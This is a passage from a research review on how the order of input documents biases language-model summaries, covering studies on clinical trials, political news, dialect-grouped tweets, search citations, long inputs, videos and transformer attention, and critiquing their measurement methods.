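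*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), another September study, tested models on diagnostic cases in which they received findings step by step and could submit a diagnosis before seeing them all. The researchers shuffled the findings up to a chosen point in each case and kept the later ones in place. Shuffling changed 29.0% to 52.9% of final outcomes. Those figures overstate the effect of order, because a model that stopped early in one run hadn't seen the same evidence in both. Among pairs of runs that reached the chosen point in both orders, 6.2% to 20.6% still ended differently, excluding one small model that rarely got that far. At that point the models had given the candidate diagnoses nearly the same probabilities in both runs, so small differences in belief were enough to produce different diagnoses.

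Experts take 67 weeks on average to write a systematic review, and companies already sell tools that use language models to speed up the work. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models combine trials. It gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked 284 questions about the reviews' conclusions. The possible answers were that an outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, that the effect was uncertain, or that the data were insufficient. DeepSeek V3 did best, answering 62% correctly, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60%. Both date from before mid-2025, and current models probably score higher.

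DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions when every study, taken alone, pointed to the review's conclusion, but on only 41% when none did. The three trials in the earlier example, each insignificant alone but significant together, would fall in the second group. The models also tended to avoid answering that an effect was uncertain. When a model gives a firm answer that the studies don't clearly support, their order could affect which answer it gives.

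### A test that would settle the dispute

An experiment could show whether today's models have the problem and whether both older studies were right. It would need systematic reviews with ten or more trials each, preferably published after the models' training ended so that the models couldn't already know the conclusions. Each model would summarize each review's trials in, say, 20 random orders and 20 times in one fixed order. People, or a program far more accurate than RobotReviewer, would sort the conclusions into Polzak and colleagues' five categories. The researchers would also compute ROUGE scores and repeat the runs after removing enough trials to reverse the combined result.

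If the shuffled runs disagreed no more often than the repeated ones, order would not be the cause, and the variation that DeYoung and colleagues saw in GPT-4 might also have been noise. If the shuffled runs disagreed more often while the average ROUGE score stayed level, both studies would be right about what they measured. The experiment should also record how close each combined result is to the threshold for significance. If conclusions changed only near the threshold, the summaries would be leaving out real uncertainty, and a prompt asking the model to state it might solve most of the problem. Changes in collections with a clear combined result would be much more serious.

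*MedMeta* (2026), an existing benchmark in which models write the conclusion of a meta-analysis from the abstracts of its studies, could supply the collections and the task. Its prompt would need changing because it instructs the model to look for "central, affirmative findings" and reduce them to one main message, which encourages a firm verdict even when the trials are evenly divided.

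## Whose view a summary reflects when news articles and tweets are reordered

A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still lean towards one side. Suppose three newspapers report the closure of an abortion clinic, one sympathetic to abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed, and a model summarises their articles in eight sentences. Four sentences draw on whichever article came first in the prompt, and two draw on each of the others. A reader who checks the summary against the articles will find no errors, because it has high faithfulness, meaning that the sources support what it says. But its coverage, meaning how much of each document's content appears in the summary, favours the newspaper that came first.

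This kind of slant is harder to notice than a reversed verdict on a film or a drug. Political disputes have no equivalent of a film's Tomatometer score to check a summary against, and two summaries that favor different sides may not contradict each other.

### Three articles on abortion in six orders

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, looked for such a lean in summaries of abortion news. Ma collected 120 articles from six American sources, including *The New York Times*, *The Hill* and the Associated Press, and labelled each as for abortion rights, neutral or against, based on its text rather than the outlet's reputation. Ma then made 40 sets of three articles of similar length, one per stance, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise each set in all six orders. The prompt mentioned the differing stances and asked for a neutral overview of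 150 to 220 words that "fairly represents all sides".

Ma compared each of the 240 summaries with each of its three articles, using three measures. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. BERTScore uses a small language model to match each token in one text with the token nearest in meaning in the other, so a paraphrase can also score well. SummaC estimates how well the article supports the summary's statements.

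Summaries had higher BERTScore similarity to an article when that article came first in the input. The table shows the average differences in score between positions and the share of the variation in scores that position explains.

| Article | First minus second | First minus third | Second minus third | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For abortion rights | 0.038 | 0.028 | −0.010 | 7.2% |
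| Neutral | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.001 | 7.1% |
| Against abortion rights | 0.024 | 0.021 | −0.003 | 3.8% |

Second and third place did not differ detectably, so only the first article had an advantage, and it was modest. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, Ma's statistics imply that a randomly chosen first-place score is higher than a randomly chosen later-place score for the same stance 61% to 68% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

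Ma found no significant effect of position on ROUGE-L or SummaC after correcting for the number of tests, but this is weak evidence against an effect. Articles for abortion rights came close to significance on ROUGE-L ($p = 0.055$), and the analysis treated the 80 scores for each position as unrelated, although all three positions used the same 40 articles. Comparing each article with itself across positions would have removed the differences between articles and probably made any effect easier to see. The SummaC scores had another weakness, because Ma split long articles into passages and averaged the support over all of them. If one passage out of ten fully supports a summary and the others don't support it at all, the article scores only about 0.1.

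BERTScore also has limits. Its model reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and Ma describes splitting the articles for SummaC but not for BERTScore, so for longer articles the score may reflect only the opening paragraphs. It also measures similarity of content and wording, not of opinion. Ma matched the articles in a set by length and describes no matching by event, so a summary could resemble the first article simply because it took more names and facts from it. Ma thinks the model adopts the first article's vocabulary and line of argument. That may be right, but Ma did not measure the stance of the summaries and leaves this to future work. The experiment does show that the first article influenced the summaries more than the others did, even though the prompt asked for fairness.

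Ma reports no repeated runs in the same order, so how much the summaries vary by chance is unknown. This matters less than it would for a flip rate, because random variation should not systematically favour whichever article comes first.

The result covers one topic and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced. The model may also be unrepresentative, since it was among the most position-biased judges in Norman and colleagues' test.

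### Tweets grouped by dialect

The order of documents can do more harm when it groups their writers, for example by region or language. Someone who exports customer comments from a database may get them sorted this way without asking.

Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, studied this situation with models that are now old. They used 25 sets of 90 tweets, each set on a single topic. Each set had 30 tweets in African-American English, 30 in what the dataset calls Hispanic-aligned language and 30 in White-aligned language. Seven models wrote a five-sentence summary of each set in each of four orders. Three orders grouped the tweets by dialect, each starting with a different dialect, and the fourth mixed the dialects.

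For each summary $S$, the researchers measured its similarity in meaning to each group's tweets $D_g$ and took the difference between the best- and worst-represented groups:

$$\Delta_{\text{fair}} = \max_g \, \text{sim}(S, D_g) - \min_g \, \text{sim}(S, D_g)$$

The first two columns of numbers below give this gap. The last column, calculated from the published similarities, shows how much closer the summary was to a group when that group came first than when another group came first.

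| Model | Gap, grouped (average of three) | Gap, mixed | Gain from coming first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primera | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| BART | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| LED | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| T5 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Pegasus | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.05 | 0.05 | under 0.01 |

Across the models, the summaries' similarity to the White-aligned tweets averaged 0.49 when those tweets came first and 0.36 when either of the other groups did. Ordinary quality measures, which compare the summaries with human-written ones, barely changed. The average ROUGE-L score stayed between 0.14 and 0.15, and the average BERTScore between 0.49 and 0.51. A developer who checked only these scores would have seen no problem. Average scores also barely changed when Giorgi and colleagues shuffled documents.

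Truncation may explain some of the effect. The standard version of BART accepts 1,024 tokens, and 90 tweets can easily exceed that, so the software may have cut off the last group. Truncation can't explain all of the effect, because Primera and LED accept much longer inputs and also favoured the first group.

In Olabisi and Agrawal's study, Claude 3 Opus's summaries were closest to the White-aligned tweets and furthest from the African-American English ones in all four arrangements, including the one that began with African-American English. Mixing the tweets did not reduce this gap. Perhaps a summary in standard English naturally resembles tweets in standard English. These results don't fit the study's conclusion that all the models favoured whichever group came first. A summary can therefore represent groups unequally without any order effect, so a test of representation has to vary the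 order to find out whether order is the cause.

### A study of political news that found no effect

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They collected 742 articles on 181 news events, with at least one article on each event from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning publisher. Thirteen open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, each summarised every event four times, once with the articles in random order and once each with a left, centre and right article first.

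Which article came first made little difference to the scores. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, typically varied by less than 0.02 between the four runs. For Gemma 3 12B, for example, it ranged from 0.374 to 0.381. The researchers also compared the random order with each of the other three on five measures of fairness. None of the 195 tests across the 13 models was significant. They conclude that position bias is no longer a serious problem in this task.

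However, their ROUGE scores could not have detected the effect that Ma found. Having no human-written summaries, Huang and colleagues compared each summary with all of its source articles, whereas Ma looked at each article's score separately. Suppose a summary's similarity to article $i$ is $s_i$, plus a bonus $\delta$ if that article comes first. The average over $n$ articles is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\delta + \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\Big) = \bar{s} + \frac{\delta}{n}$$

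An average over all the articles can't show that the first one is favoured, because some article always comes first and the average rises by the same amount whichever one it is. With three articles and a bonus of 0.03 for the first, about the size of Ma's, the average rises by 0.01 in every order, so the difference between orders is zero.

The fairness measures have a similar weakness. One of them, Equal Fairness, uses a classifier to label each sentence as left, centre or right, and takes the difference between the largest and smallest shares. Suppose a summary is 50% left, 30% centre and 20% right when a left article comes first, and 20% left, 30% centre and 50% right when a right article comes first. The difference is 30 points both times, even though the largest share has moved from left to right.

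The gap would reveal such a change if a model already leaned one way. On events with equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, the classifier rated Gemma 3 27B's output as 66% right, 25% left and 9% centre. If the first article strongly affected the politics of its summaries, putting a left article first should have narrowed the gap and putting a right article first should have widened it. The gap was 0.579 with a left article first and 0.583 with a right article first, so a large political shift seems unlikely, at least for this model.

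The tests could have missed a small shift. With 195 comparisons and no true differences, about ten results should fall below the usual threshold of $p = 0.05$ by chance, and the average $p$-value should be about 0.5. Huang and colleagues found none below the threshold and an average of 0.61. The comparisons overlap, so fewer than ten would not be surprising, but these figures suggest that the tests were too conservative. This is probably because they treated two runs over the same 181 events as unrelated samples, which lets large differences between events hide small differences between orders.

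The researchers could settle this by rescoring their existing summaries against the first article alone. They could use the measure from *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025). For each summary sentence, it estimates the probability that the best-matching passage of a document supports it, then averages over the sentences. Using the best passage avoids the dilution in Ma's SummaC scores. Subtracting the average for all the documents shows which ones the summary covers more than the rest. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi group the results by attributes such as political leaning, but a tester could group them by place in the prompt instead. If order had no effect, the average difference would be zero for every place.

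### Which sources newer models cite

Such a test is simpler when the model cites its sources, because software can count the citations. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, gave two small commercial models 100 questions, mostly about home internet service, with eight real web sources for each. They rotated the sources so that each appeared once in every position. GPT-5.4 nano cited a given source in 60% of its answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cited a given source in 57% to 59% of its answers, whatever its position.

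The first source still had an advantage in a 2026 model, but not in every model, and it had none in a newer relative of the model that Ma tested. But citations don't measure influence, because an answer can cite all eight sources and take most of its argument from one.

*Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, which studies how models judge evidence given in different orders, reports stronger position biases in newer models than in their predecessors, so we can't assume that the problem will fade with each new generation.

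The size of the effect also depends heavily on the prompt. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) tested Gemma 4, an open model from Google, on pairs of texts that disagreed about a fact. The way the prompt presented each source shifted the model's answer by 1.05 on a logarithmic scale, about four times the effect of which text came first (0.27). With the same disagreement, the effect of position varied at least fivefold depending on the wording of the headers and how much text the two documents shared. Ma's differences of 0.02 to 0.04 may therefore be due as much to the prompt Ma used as to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Labeling one article "official report" and another "blog post" may also tilt a summary more than any reordering would.

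### When popular sources always come first

If the order is random, the advantage of coming first goes to different sources in different summaries, so it evens out over many readers. Search systems rank their results instead, and Ma warns that AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results, may give more weight to higher-ranked articles and so skew how readers see a topic.

Consider a system that ranks pages by how many visits they have had. Two pages on a disputed question are equally relevant and well written, but they take opposite sides. One has had 1,010 visits and the other 1,000. The system puts the slightly more popular page first and, because other pages fall between them, the less popular one eighth. Suppose the model that writes the answers cites sources at GPT-5.4 nano's rates. Over 10,000 answers, it cites the first page 6,000 times and the eighth 4,300 times.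 If one citation in ten leads to a visit, the pages gain 600 and 430 visits:

| | Popular page (first) | Other page (eighth) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits before | 1,010 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Citations in 10,000 answers | 6,000 | 4,300 | 1,700 |
| New visits | 600 | 430 | 170 |
| Visits after | 1,610 | 1,430 | 180 |

The popular page started with a lead of 1%, which is almost no evidence of its merit. Because of that lead, the ranking put it first every time. The model's preference for the first source then increased the lead to 13%, which keeps the page first in the next round. If the sources were in random order, both pages would get the same number of new visits on average, and the lead would stay at about 10 visits. Readers would also get answers that lean in different directions, whereas here the same side has the advantage in all 10,000 answers.

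Real search systems don't match this example exactly. In Chen and Koudas's data, the preference for prominent sources and the preference for the first source appeared in different products. They used links from other websites as a sign of a page's standing, and compared pages within the same website. A one-standard-deviation increase in linking websites was associated with 34% more citations from Gemini but only 4% more from ChatGPT. However, ChatGPT's model favoured the first source, while Gemini's did not. ChatGPT may favour prominent sources in another way. Websites that its model would recommend without searching ranked 1.38 times higher in its search results, and at equal rank they had 1.6 times the odds of being cited. A well-known site could therefore benefit from both its name and its position in the results.

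AI Overviews may not follow Google's ordinary ranking closely. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) cites an audit of 55,393 trending queries in which nearly 30% of the websites that AI Overviews cited did not appear in the ordinary results for the same queries. Unless outsiders know the order in which Google passes documents to its model, they can't tell which sources would benefit if the model favored the first document.

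*What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) quotes a study by Alipour and colleagues that found AI search citations biased towards already prominent voices. Input order is only one possible explanation, since prominent sources may also be more relevant or more common in the model's training data.

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) estimated how much each document contributed to a model's answer. When the documents were ranked by relevance and the models were told so, the first ones contributed most. When the researchers shuffled them, the contributions were even across positions, which suggests that the models had been following the documents' usefulness or the stated ranking rather than position. These prompts were fairly short, and the questions were factual. In a political dispute, a ranking by popularity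 gives a model much less reason than a ranking by relevance to prefer the view that comes first.

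## The beginning, middle and end of long inputs

Ma's summaries drew most on the first of three articles. Summaries of longer inputs may also show the lost-in-the-middle pattern that Nelson Liu and colleagues found in question answering. They could count correct answers, but a summary has no single right answer and may draw on every document, so researchers must first trace its sentences to their sources.

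### Tracing a sentence to its source

The easiest method is to look for words that the summary shares with its source. In *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023) listed the pairs of neighbouring words (bigrams) in each summary, found where they occurred in the source, and counted the matches in each twentieth of the text. They tested six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, on ten datasets. Bigrams in the models' summaries came from the first fifth of the source much more often than bigrams in human-written ones did.

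They then matched whole sentences, using only text that fit within the model's input limit. For each summary, they picked the source sentences that together shared the most words with it. The first and last tenths of the input contained more of these sentences than the parts in between, most clearly for medical papers and screenplays.

Journalists usually put the main facts first, so a good news summary will draw mostly on the opening of the article. *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra, 2024) therefore measures position bias as the difference between which parts of an article a model draws on and which parts a human writer does.

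### Separating coverage from faithfulness

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, trace summary sentences to source documents by checking every sentence against every document. They use a faithfulness checker, a model that classifies whether a document supports a sentence.

The average of all the scores for one document mostly reflects how much of the summary comes from that document, rather than how faithful the summary is to it. In their example, five documents have nothing in common, and each of a summary's five sentences accurately reports one of them. Each document supports only one sentence in five, so its average is 20%, although the summary contains no errors. If eight of ten accurate sentences came from the first document and two from the third, the averages would be 80% and 20%. The third document's lower average could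 be mistaken for a loss of accuracy in the middle of the input, when the summary has only given that document less space.

Wan and colleagues therefore assign each sentence to the document that supports it best, and use only that score. If $M(d_i, s_j)$ is the checker's score for document $i$ and sentence $j$, then

$$\text{source}(s_j) = \arg\max_i M(d_i, s_j), \qquad \text{faithfulness}(s_j) = \max_i M(d_i, s_j)$$

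The average score of the sentences assigned to a document then shows how accurately the summary reports that document, regardless of how much space it gets. The method works less well for invented sentences, because it assigns them to whichever document scores highest even though none supports them. A separate program trained to match summary sentences to sources gave broadly similar positions, with a correlation of 0.74.

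### Moving the most important documents

Wan and colleagues used six datasets. MultiNews has news articles, MultiXScience has scientific abstracts, and ArXiv and PubMed have scientific papers, whose sections the researchers treated as separate documents. They took 100 examples from each of these four datasets, with five documents per example. DiverseSumm has ten news articles per example, and SummHay has 100 documents. The summarisers were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two Llama 3.1 models and two Mixtral models. For SummHay, the researchers reused existing summaries by GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All of these models are now old.

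With the documents in their original order, faithfulness on ArXiv, PubMed and MultiNews was generally highest for the first and last documents and lowest for those in the middle. On MultiXScience, it was highest for the first document. On SummHay, the three models differed, but all were less faithful to the middle documents.

We can't tell from the original order whether position is the cause, especially in scientific papers, where the first and last sections contain different kinds of material from the rest. The researchers therefore ranked the documents by similarity to a human-written summary and moved the most similar to the top, middle or bottom of the input. DiverseSumm has no human-written summaries, so they left it out. The table gives the faithfulness of the whole summary, in percent.

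| Dataset | Range | Important at top | In middle | At bottom | Original order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummHay | 19.1 | 66.4 | 68.7 | 85.5 | 75.6 |
| ArXiv | 5.4 | 77.2 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| PubMed | 3.1 | 80.6 | 83.5 | 80.4 | 82.3 |
| MultiNews | 2.5 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 83.1 | 83.1 |
| MultiXScience | 2.5 | 75.6 | 73.5 | 75.6 | 76.0 |

The middle was the worst place on MultiNews and MultiXScience, but only by about 2 points, and it was the best place on PubMed. Wan and colleagues give no margins of error. If each average had a standard error of 1.2 points, the gap between the best and worst of four placements would typically be 2.5 points by chance alone. These differences are therefore weak evidence of a position effect.

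The 19.1 points on SummHay are much harder to attribute to chance, but they are an average across models that differed in which order worked better. *Summary of a Haystack* (2024), which introduced the dataset, reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did better with the relevant documents at the bottom, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did better with them at the top. Putting the important documents last, as the average suggests, would have made Gemini's summaries worse.

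Wan and colleagues think that models shift their focus towards the end as inputs grow longer. SummHay differs from the other sets in its models and task as well as its length, so the table can't confirm this. Some support comes from a separate test in which models summarised one document, then two, and so on. On ArXiv, PubMed and DiverseSumm, faithfulness first fell and then recovered as documents were added, which would fit a model that starts to rely on the last documents. But those inputs had at most ten documents, far fewer than SummHay.

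All of these scores come from MiniCheck, a small checker that the researchers chose for its low cost. They had compared its judgments with human ones using balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on faithful text and on unfaithful text. Guessing scores 50%. MiniCheck averaged 61.4% over eight datasets, but only 54.7% on MultiNews and 43.5% on DiverseSumm. It receives one document at a time, without that document's position in the prompt, so its mistakes should obscure a position effect more often than create one. But it is too inaccurate to settle questions about differences of 2 or 3 points.

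### When the checker depends on order

GPT-4o was a slightly better checker, with an average balanced accuracy of 64.1% when it read all the documents at once. But its accuracy changed when Wan and colleagues reordered the documents, even though the summaries and the human verdicts stayed the same. On MultiNews, it scored 52.2% with the documents in their original order and 60.0% with the most important ones first, a difference of 7.8 points. The gap between the best and worst orders was 6.0 points on a set of chemistry papers, 5.4 on PubMed and 2.4 on both ArXiv and DiverseSumm, and no single order was best on every dataset.

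The MultiNews figure is based on 90 summaries, so each score has a margin of error of at least 10 points. Comparing the same summaries in two orders is more precise, but the researchers report no repeated runs with the order unchanged, so some of the difference may be noise. On the other hand, the scores are averages, so they may understate how many individual verdicts changed.

A checker with a position bias can make a summariser appear to have one. Suppose 90% of a summary's sentences are accurate, wherever in the input they come from, and the checker never accepts an inaccurate one. If it accepts 95% of the accurate sentences when the supporting document is first or last, but only 85% when that document is in the middle, measured faithfulness will be 85.5% for the ends and 76.5% for the middle. The checker's bias causes the whole 9-point gap. A checker with the opposite bias could hide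 a real weakness in the middle.

This casts doubt on any study that gives a language model the full collection and asks it to score summaries by position. Ravaut and colleagues, who used GPT-3.5 as one of their five measures, warn that it may misjudge summaries whose content comes from the middle. The problem doesn't affect DeYoung and colleagues' results on film reviews and clinical trials, because their tools read only the summary. A simple remedy is to give GPT-4o one document at a time and take the highest score. This method had an average balanced accuracy of 63.3%, almost as good as giving the model everything at once, and the order of the documents can't affect the score.

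### A better way to match reworded sentences

In *Not Lost After All*, Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the evidence that models neglect the middle of their inputs comes from matching summary sentences to the wrong source sentences. Bigram matching can't trace a sentence that the model has reworded, and in XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, about 84% of the summaries' bigrams don't occur in the article. One XSum summary says that leading Liberal Democrats "have lost three strongholds in the Highlands and Islands". Bigram matching traced it to a sentence urging party members to hold their heads high. The correct source, a sentence about the party's defeat in Scotland, shares almost no wording with the summary.

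Rahimi and colleagues compared each summary sentence with every source sentence using a cross-encoder, a model that reads two sentences together and scores how close they are in meaning. BERTScore, by contrast, encodes the two texts separately and then compares them. The researchers ranked the source sentences by score and kept those that came before the largest drop in score and were also at least half a standard deviation above the average.

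They tested the method on 2,000 summaries from *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization* (Suhara and Alikaniotis, 2024). Professional annotators had marked the true source sentences for each summary. The table shows the share of each method's chosen sentences that were correct.

| Method | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Bigrams | 50% | 59% |
| BERTScore | 69% | 72% |
| Cross-encoder | 78% | 78% |

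The cross-encoder is clearly better, but about one in five of its choices is still wrong. Both test sets consist of single news articles, and Suhara and Alikaniotis leave collections of several documents to future work, so it is unknown how well the method traces a sentence to one of five overlapping reports.

With this tool, Rahimi and colleagues examined GPT-3.5 and four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. On single news articles and chats, they found no sign of a U-shape, and the models drew on slightly later material than human writers did. For CNN/DailyMail, the average position of this material was 0.32 for the human summaries and 0.36 to 0.42 for the models, where 0 is the start of the text and 1 is the end.

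In a second experiment, they joined unrelated texts into pairs, 500 from each of three datasets, and had the models summarise each pair in both orders. The order changed how many sentences a model used from a given text in 13 of 15 tests, and models usually used more from the second text. Mistral-7B used 4.58 sentences from a news article when it came first and 5.42 when it came second. Llama 3.2 1B used more from a chat when it came first, 3.41 sentences compared with 2.58 when it came second.

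Rahimi and colleagues call these effects modest and emphasise instead that, in 27 of 30 comparisons, reordering the pair made no significant difference to which part of each text the model drew on. A model that preferred an article's opening did so whether the article came first or second. This supports their view that models choose content on its merits, but it concerns only choices within a document. How much each document contributes matters more to someone summarising trials or reviews, and order changed that by up to a quarter, even though the model was told to give the key point of each article.

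In their third experiment, Rahimi and colleagues used long inputs. On government reports, the models chose content much as human writers did. On scientific papers, some models took too much from the beginning and end. Mistral-7B drew 38% of its content from the first section, compared with 27% for the human summaries. The researchers interpret this as the models adapting to how scientists write. But the human writers summarised the same papers and relied less on the introductions and conclusions, even though those sections state the main results.

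For collections of news articles (Multi-News), the median position of the content used was close to 0.5. They conclude from this that the middle isn't lost, but a summary that took 40% of its content from the first fifth of the input, 40% from the last fifth and 20% from everything between would also have a median of 0.5. The full distributions are better evidence. For four of the five models, the share of content taken from before any given point differed from the human share by less than 3 percentage points, so a pronounced U-shape would have shown up as a larger difference unless the human summaries had it too. For the fifth, Mistral-7B, the largest difference was 22 points.

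### Which earlier findings this weakens

*Not Lost After All* mainly casts doubt on the maps that Ravaut and colleagues made by matching shared words. On the annotated news summaries, bigram matching underestimated how much content came from the beginnings of articles and overestimated how much came from the ends. Correcting that error would reduce the apparent preference for endings but increase the preference for beginnings, so it would remove only one side of the U. Word overlap is also weak evidence of no effect when summaries reword their sources, which is another reason to doubt Huang and colleagues' reassuring ROUGE scores for political news.

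Another experiment by Ravaut and colleagues is more reliable because it doesn't require tracing sentences. They gave models one relevant document among four or six unrelated ones, labelled it as relevant, and asked for a summary of that document alone. The summaries scored noticeably lower when the document was neither first nor last. Some models did best when it came first, one when it came last, and Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 when it came at either end. GPT-3.5's writing was equally coherent wherever the document was, so a reader would have had no hint that the content was worse. However, the task is closer to lookup than to combining sources, and models have become much better at lookup since 2023.

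A further test by Ravaut and colleagues supports Rahimi and colleagues. The test kept the first and last of five news articles and replaced the three between them with unrelated ones. The five models kept 78% to 90% of their original performance, compared with 91% to 100% when the prompt contained only the first and last articles. The models were evidently reading the middle, since the unrelated articles would otherwise have done no harm. Ravaut and colleagues concluded instead that models largely ignore the middle, because scores fell only moderately.

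### Conversations

Chats and meetings don't follow the conventions of news writing, so their important points can come anywhere. Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues (2025), in *PoSum-Bench*, had ten open models and GPT-4o summarise 2,773 conversations, 500 of them French customer-service calls and the rest in English. They treated the sentences least similar in meaning to anything in the summary as skipped, and scored whether those sentences lay nearer the beginning or the end of the conversation.

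The ten open models' average bias was 1.34 to 1.62 for short English conversations, under 0.1 for medium ones and 0.03 for long ones. Sun and colleagues warn that the long summaries may simply cover too little for a bias to be visible. The formula itself is a bigger problem. For $k$ skipped sentences, with $r_i$ depending on where sentence $i$ lies, each of the two bias scores is

$$B = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, r_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i = 1$$

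The weights already add up to 1, so dividing by $k$ again makes the score shrink as a conversation gets longer, regardless of what the model does. In the researchers' own checks, artificial summaries copied entirely from the first 15% of a conversation scored 1.48 for short conversations and 0.14 for long ones. The weights also grow exponentially with sentence length, so a skipped sentence counts about 20 times as much as one three words shorter.

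The counts of summaries that leaned each way are more useful. For short English conversations, 37% to 47% of the open models' summaries leaned towards the beginning and 23% to 32% towards the end. For GPT-4o, the figures were 61% and 29%. For long conversations, the split was nearly even for every model. This is reasonable evidence of a mild preference for openings in short conversations, but nobody reordered the conversations, so the openings may simply contain more of what matters. The score also compares only the beginning with the end, so it can't show whether the summaries neglect the middle.

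### Several videos at once

Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, measured the middle positions separately. In June 2026, they gave nine video models two or four short clips at a time and asked for a separate summary of each. They rotated the clips so that each appeared once in every position. For most clips, GPT-5.1 judged what share of a human-written description the summary covered. GPT-5.1 saw the texts for only one clip at a time, so the order of the clips could not bias its judgments.

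If $C_1$ to $C_4$ are the coverage scores for the four positions, the two measures are

$$\text{first-to-last bias} = \frac{-C_1 - \tfrac{1}{3}C_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}C_3 + C_4}{C_1 + C_2 + C_3 + C_4}, \qquad \text{middle gap} = \frac{C_2 + C_3}{2} - \frac{C_1 + C_4}{2}$$

If a model's coverage of four successive parts of an input is 44%, 40%, 40% and 44%, its first-to-last bias is zero because the two halves balance, but its middle gap is −4 points because it covers the middle less than the ends. InternVL3.5-14B showed a similar pattern on short leisure videos, with a first-to-last bias of 0.07% and a middle gap of −2.65 points.

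The table gives averages over the six four-video settings, calculated from the published figures. A positive bias favours later videos.

| Model | First-to-last bias (%) | Middle gap (points) | Settings with a weaker middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | −1.3 | −2.1 | 6 of 6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | −0.8 | −1.7 | 5 of 6 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | −1.4 | −1.6 | 5 of 6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −1.1 | −1.3 | 5 of 6 |
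| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.4 | −1.1 | 5 of 6 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 4 of 6 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 2.4 | −0.1 | 3 of 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3 | 0.0 | 3 of 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |

The open models had a weaker middle in 33 of 42 settings, which would rarely happen by chance if position made no difference. The two commercial models had a weaker middle in only 5 of 12 settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead favoured later videos in all six settings.

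The gaps are small, each setting had only 27 groups of videos, and the models ran at a temperature of 0.9. When Xu and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B on the short videos in all 24 orders instead of four, its average middle gap shrank from −1.10 to −0.41 points. Part of the original gap therefore came from noise or from which videos happened to be next to each other.

A model's bias on two videos didn't predict its bias on four. On pairs of short household videos, GPT-5.4 strongly favoured the first and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second, with biases of −15% and +18%. With four such videos, both had a bias of about 2% towards the later ones. Xu and colleagues also point out that a model whose summaries are all vague will show little bias, since it has few details to lose in any position.

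They also found a different kind of error, in which details from one video appeared in the summary of another. For example, a model wrote that a reindeer drinking coffee was holding an ice cream cone, when it was a boy in another video who held the cone. The researchers confirmed 52 such sentences when the instructions came before the videos and 96 when they came after, under 1% of all sentences in both cases. Wan and colleagues' method would miss some of these errors because it counts a sentence as faithful if any document supports it. A summary that attributed one trial's result to another could pass.

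## Why a transformer's output depends on order

Almost every model discussed so far is a transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Two parts of the design, the causal mask and position encodings, make its output depend on the order of its input. The size of the effect and the positions it favours also depend on how developers train the model and how users write the prompt.

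### Attention, the causal mask and position encodings

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and revises these vectors in a series of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information between tokens. The model scores how relevant each token is to each other token and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then computes each token's new vector as a weighted average. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of token $j$ for token $i$, the weight is

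$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The sum stops at $k = i$ because of the causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Developers train these models to predict the next token, and without the mask the model could copy that token from the text ahead.

Attention has no built-in information about where a token is. Without a mask or position encodings, a model could not distinguish "the drug beat the placebo" from "the placebo beat the drug". Position encodings supply this information. Some models add a different vector for each place in the input. ALiBi instead lowers the attention score between two tokens by a fixed amount for each token of distance between them. Many current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates the vectors used to compute these scores by an angle proportional to each token's place, so that the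 scores depend on the distance between tokens.

### Two documents and a question

Suppose that the input is two documents, $a$ and $b$, each one token long, followed by a question $q$. The model has a causal mask but no position encoding. In the first layer, the question's new vector is

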